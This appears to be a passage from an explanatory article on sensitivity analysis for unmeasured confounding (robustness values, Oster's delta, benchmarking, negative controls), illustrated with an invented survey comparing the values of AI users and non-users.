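Researchers can also narrow the range with an instrument, something that affects whether people use AI but is otherwise unrelated to their values. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines an instrument with a limit on confounding, which produced narrower confidence sets in numerical experiments than the limit alone. The paper applies the method to the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment to study how Medicaid, a US public health insurance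 programme, affects emergency-department visits. For AI, a lottery for chatbot access would be a good instrument. An employer's decision to provide AI would be a weaker one, because people partly choose their employers.

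## How strong is unmeasured confounding likely to be?

Γ, E-values and Λ measure how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a finding. They don't show whether such a confounder exists, so researchers have to judge that from other evidence. Most start with the characteristics they did measure.

In the invented survey, that means age. Users are 2.33 times as likely as non-users to be under 50 (70% against 30%), and younger non-users are 1.56 times as likely as older ones to agree with the item (56% against 36%). A confounder with these ratios could inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.26, which is called the bounding factor. The age-adjusted risk ratio is 1.20, so a second confounder as strong as age could explain the whole remaining gap.

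For age, the bounding factor gives a fairer comparison than Γ. Being under 50 multiplies the odds of using AI by 5.4, far more than the Γ of 1.52 at which bias alone could explain the gap. But that threshold is for a confounder that perfectly predicts people's answers, and age predicts them poorly.

Few characteristics are likely to be as strongly linked to AI use as age, but it is much easier to think of ones that predict values better than age does, most obviously people's earlier values.

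### Weak and overlapping benchmarks

A weak benchmark can make any finding look safe. Suppose the invented survey had also recorded region, and northerners were 5 percentage points more likely to agree. Suppose too that the share of people living in the north differed by 2 points between users and non-users of the same age. Region would then account for 0.1 points of the gap (0.02 × 5). A researcher could truthfully report that a confounder would need to cause 100 times as much bias as region to explain the remaining 10 points, even though prior values explained all 10 in the earlier example.

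A strong characteristic can also look weak if the survey records others that overlap with it. Researchers often measure a characteristic's strength by leaving it out and seeing what changes. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) does this for weighted comparisons by recalculating the weights without one characteristic at a time. If a survey records education, income and occupation, leaving out income may change little because the other two contain much of the same information. The paper therefore suggests leaving out related characteristics together.

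The opposite error is to compare the full strength of an unmeasured characteristic with the benchmark, even though adjustment has already removed part of its influence. After adjustment for age, for example, only the difference in religious upbringing between users and non-users of the same age still matters.

Even with a good benchmark, we are judging unmeasured characteristics only by analogy with measured ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the relative importance of the two depends on which characteristics a survey happened to record. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that bias from measured characteristics need not be informative about bias from unmeasured ones.

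### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe a confounder by how much variance it explains. Let r₁ be the share of the variance in AI use that it explains among people with the same measured characteristics. Let r₂ be the share of the variance in the outcome that it explains among people who also have the same AI use. In a linear regression, leaving out this confounder causes a bias of

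√(r₂ × r₁ / (1 − r₁)) × s₂/s₁,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of AI use and the outcome that remain before the confounder is added. In the invented survey, s₁ is 0.458 and s₂ is 0.483.

The robustness value is the share that a confounder would have to explain on both sides to reduce the estimate to zero:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

f is the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom (roughly the number of respondents). For the invented survey, f is about 0.095 and the robustness value is about 9%. A confounder that explains 5% of the remaining variation in both AI use and the outcome would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

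Every confounder in this table would produce the whole 10-point gap:

| Confounder | Remaining variance in agreement that it explains | Remaining variance in AI use that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong on both sides | 9% | 9% |
| Religious upbringing, in the earlier example | 15% | 5.7% |
| Prior values, in the earlier example | 61% | 1.4% |
| Predicts answers perfectly | 100% | 0.9% |

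For prior values, the formula gives a bias of √(0.614 × 0.0144/0.9856) × 0.483/0.458 = 0.10, or 10 points. A researcher might wrongly dismiss prior values because they explained only 1.4% of the variance in AI use, well below the robustness value of 9%. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) restates that if a confounder explains a smaller share of the variance than the robustness value in either the treatment or the outcome, it must explain a larger share in the other to reduce the estimate to zero.

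Like the E-value, the robustness value assumes that a confounder is as strongly related to AI use as to the outcome. This makes comparisons of values look more robust than they are, because the most likely confounder, prior values, is related much more strongly to current values than to AI use. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend also reporting the figure in the last row of the table, which assumes that the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. For comparisons of values, that figure (0.9%) is more realistic than the robustness value (9%).

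Readers can estimate the robustness value of many published studies from just a t-value and the degrees of freedom. The January 2026 study by Perlis and colleagues measured depression rather than values, and found that daily AI users scored 1.08 points higher on depression. Its confidence interval implies a robustness value of roughly 3%. A confounder that explained half of the remaining variance in depression scores would need to explain only about 0.15% of the remaining variance in AI use.

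### Benchmarks that allow for the missing confounder

In the invented survey, age explains 16% of the variance in AI use and 3.5% of the remaining variance in agreement. Putting these figures into the bias formula suggests that a second confounder like age would account for 8.6 points of the gap and leave 1.4. Cinelli and Hazlett call this informal benchmarking and advise against it. For a confounder as strong as age but unrelated to it, their own method replaces the 16% with 19% and the 3.5% with up to 5.3%. Such a confounder could account for as much as 11.8 points, in which case AI use would have lowered agreement by 1.8 points.

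The informal figures are too low for two reasons. First, adjusting for age leaves less variance in AI use, so an equally strong confounder explains a larger share of it (0.16/0.84 = 19%). Second, omitting the confounder makes age look less important than it is. If being young and having some second trait both lead people to use AI, older users will be more likely than younger users to have the trait (83% compared with 64% in this example). Because the trait raises agreement, its higher frequency among older users hides part of the difference between age groups.

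Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate the problem with informal benchmarking in a simulation where the treatment has no effect and the unmeasured confounder is exactly as strong as the measured one. The regression that omits the unmeasured confounder gives an effect of 0.5. Informal benchmarking reduces this estimate only to 0.31, whereas their method correctly reduces it to zero.

Their main example is a survey of people from Darfur, in Sudan, in which those injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, and would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. One three times as strong would reduce it to 32%. Gender is a convincing benchmark because attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers but singled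 out women for sexual violence, so it is hard to think of another trait that did more to determine who was harmed within a village.

No such argument is available for AI use, which people choose for many reasons that surveys don't record. This kind of problem is why Cinelli and Hazlett set no threshold for a good robustness value. They write that even a value of 15% would hardly be good news in a poorly controlled study where nobody understands what leads people to take up the treatment.

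### How stable values are

How strongly prior values confound the comparison depends on how well they predict present values. Psychologists measure this with rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a value at two times. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) questioned 270 people three times, four years apart. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers younger people. *When Friends’ and Society’s Expectations Collide* measured college students' moral obligations and decisions.

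The last column of the table applies their results to the invented survey. The 10-point gap is about 0.21 standard deviations, so prior values would explain it if users and non-users of the same age had already differed in those values by 0.21 standard deviations divided by the correlation.

| People | Time between surveys | Correlation | Earlier difference that would explain the gap (standard deviations) |
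|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Young adults, first interval | 4 years | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Young adults, second interval | 4 years | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.69 |
| College students (corrected for measurement error) | 4 years | 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.40 |

All these correlations are lower than the 0.78 in the invented example, so prior values may be a weaker confounder than in that example. But the Dutch figures probably understate how stable values are. The average correlation was 0.54 for surveys one year apart and 0.53 for surveys three years apart. If the one-year correlation were this low because people's values had changed, the three-year correlation should have been clearly lower. Most of the apparent change is therefore probably noise in the answers.

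A rough calculation separates noise from real change. If the noise is constant and values change at a steady rate, the Dutch figures imply that people's true values correlate at about 0.8 over 12 years. True values would then correlate at about 0.72 with the answers people give two years later and explain about half of the variance in those answers. An earlier difference of 0.29 standard deviations in true values would be enough to explain the gap.

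Groups of people do differ by that much. In the Dutch panel, people with more education prioritized self-direction about 0.4 standard deviations more than people with less, after adjustment for sex and age. AI users and non-users of the same age could plausibly differ by somewhat less than that. The German survey found hardly any difference in self-direction or tradition, which is evidence against a large one.

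Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, also found values to be highly stable over three years, in a national sample of 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75. Stability is lower among the young, who use AI most. Over 12 years, the average correlation in the Dutch panel was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for Baby Boomers. Millennials' correlation for self-direction was only 0.27. An old survey is therefore a poorer guide to what young users valued just before they took up AI, and other influences are more likely to have changed their values since the survey.

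### Oster's coefficient-stability method

Economists often judge unmeasured confounding by how much an estimate changes when they adjust for more characteristics. If the new characteristics explain much more of the outcome but the estimate hardly moves, they infer that any remaining bias is small. The economists Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber first gave this idea a formal basis in 2005, and in 2019 Emily Oster extended their work into a method that many economists now use. Let W₁ be the combined contribution of the measured characteristics to the outcome, and W₂ that of the unmeasured ones. With Z for AI use, the method compares how strongly each is related to use:

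δ = [cov(Z, W₂)/var(W₂)] / [cov(Z, W₁)/var(W₁)].

Researchers calculate the δ that would reduce the estimate to zero, and usually call the result robust if that δ is above 1. They also have to choose how much of the variance in the outcome all characteristics, measured and unmeasured, could explain together. A common rule of thumb is 1.3 times the share already explained.

The invented survey passes this test. AI use and age together explain 6.6% of the variance in agreement, so the rule of thumb gives a maximum of 8.6%, and δ is 1.8. But adding prior values in the earlier example raises the share explained to 64%, and with that as the maximum, δ is only 0.09. Even a maximum of 28%, which corresponds to the Dutch correlation of 0.53, gives a δ of about 0.2. The rule of thumb is badly suited to values because it assumes that everything missing from the survey would add little to predicting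 people's answers.

Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found a different problem, which is that one δ can be consistent with up to three effects because the effect solves a cubic equation. As δ grows, the possible effect can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. They proved that if the size of the bias has no limit, a δ of 1 or less is enough to reverse the sign, however large the reported δ is.

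Masten and Poirier's main example is a study of 229 German towns and cities, which found that more people joined the Nazi party in places with more clubs and associations. A δ of only 0.586 is enough to reverse the sign of the estimate, even though reducing it to exactly zero requires a δ of −32, which would suggest a very robust result. They also re-examined 58 published applications. Among the robust results in their sample from five leading economics journals, the median δ was 2.46 for reaching zero and 1.21 for reversing the sign, even when they limited the bias to ten times the original estimate.

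This second problem doesn't affect the invented survey, because the effect on users cannot be below −40 points. With that limit, the δ needed to reverse the sign is still 1.8. Masten and Poirier recommend setting such limits where they are plausible, and showing every effect consistent with a range of δ.

δ itself has also been criticized because it depends on how strongly each characteristic predicts both AI use and the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett give an example in which δ is 1 even though the unmeasured confounder explains only a quarter as much variance as the measured one. The method also assumes that unmeasured characteristics are unrelated to measured ones, and *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that it can give wrong conclusions about robustness when they are related. Prior values are almost certainly related to age and education.

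### Negative controls

Benchmarks and robustness measures rely on a judgement about unobserved confounders. A negative control can reveal some of these confounders' influence directly. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a negative control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, and it must share its sources of bias with the outcome of interest. If users and non-users still differ on the negative control outcome after adjustment, something other than AI must be responsible.

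Research on flu vaccination shows why such checks are useful. According to *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*, many studies found that vaccinated older people were half as likely to die in winter as unvaccinated ones, although flu causes only about 5% of winter deaths. Flu vaccines can't prevent the other deaths, so most of the apparent benefit must have come from other differences between the groups. The review attributes these differences largely to frail people being less likely to get vaccinated.

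For AI users, the best negative control is their values before chatbots existed. Imbens and Xu recommend this placebo test, and in the invented example it gave an apparent effect of 12.5 points. That figure measures the bias in present answers only if the same confounders affected past and present answers equally. In the example, prior values had a weaker influence on later answers, so the bias in present answers was 10 points.

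Suitable data may already exist. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) validated measures of eight of Schwartz's ten values in the LISS panel, a Dutch survey with publicly available data. If researchers can find out which panel members use AI, they could compare the earlier values of members who later took it up with those of members who did not.

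Researchers could also recontact participants from their own old surveys. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* describes a team that had measured people's moral foundations in 2019 and early 2020 for other reasons, then contacted the same people again after the pandemic began.

If researchers have no measure of people's values from before they used AI, they can compare users and non-users on another outcome that AI could not plausibly have affected, such as whether people over 30 had moved away from their home region by age 25. A taste for novelty or a less religious upbringing could make people more likely both to move and to use AI. Height would be a poor choice because it has little to do with the reasons people use AI, so finding no difference in height would not be evidence against confounding by upbringing.

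Suppose 50% of people who grew up without religion had moved away, compared with 30% of others. The 25-point difference in upbringing in the earlier example would then make users 5 points more likely to have moved (0.25 × 20). Sampling error in a survey of 2,000 people is about that large, so researchers could easily miss the difference. If they found it, subtracting 5 points from the gap in values would remove only half the bias, because in this example upbringing affects values twice as strongly as it affects moving.

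A negative control can also give a false alarm. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, points out that measurement error and other problems can create a difference without any confounding. For example, if some users had a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, its invented answers about where they lived could differ from non-users' answers. Two biases in opposite directions could also cancel out and make a confounded comparison look sound.

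Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance which bias they are looking for, its likely direction and what they will count as no difference. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of them explained why the control should share its sources of bias with the main comparison.

Some methods also use negative controls to correct an estimate, but they need stronger assumptions. One combines a negative control outcome with a negative control exposure, which shares the confounders of AI use but cannot affect values. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) extends the robustness value to this design, so researchers can compare how badly the assumptions of this design and of ordinary adjustment would each have to fail to change a result. Another method uses many negative controls to estimate the typical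 size of the bias in a given kind of study. The original application used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another, far more than most surveys of values could provide.
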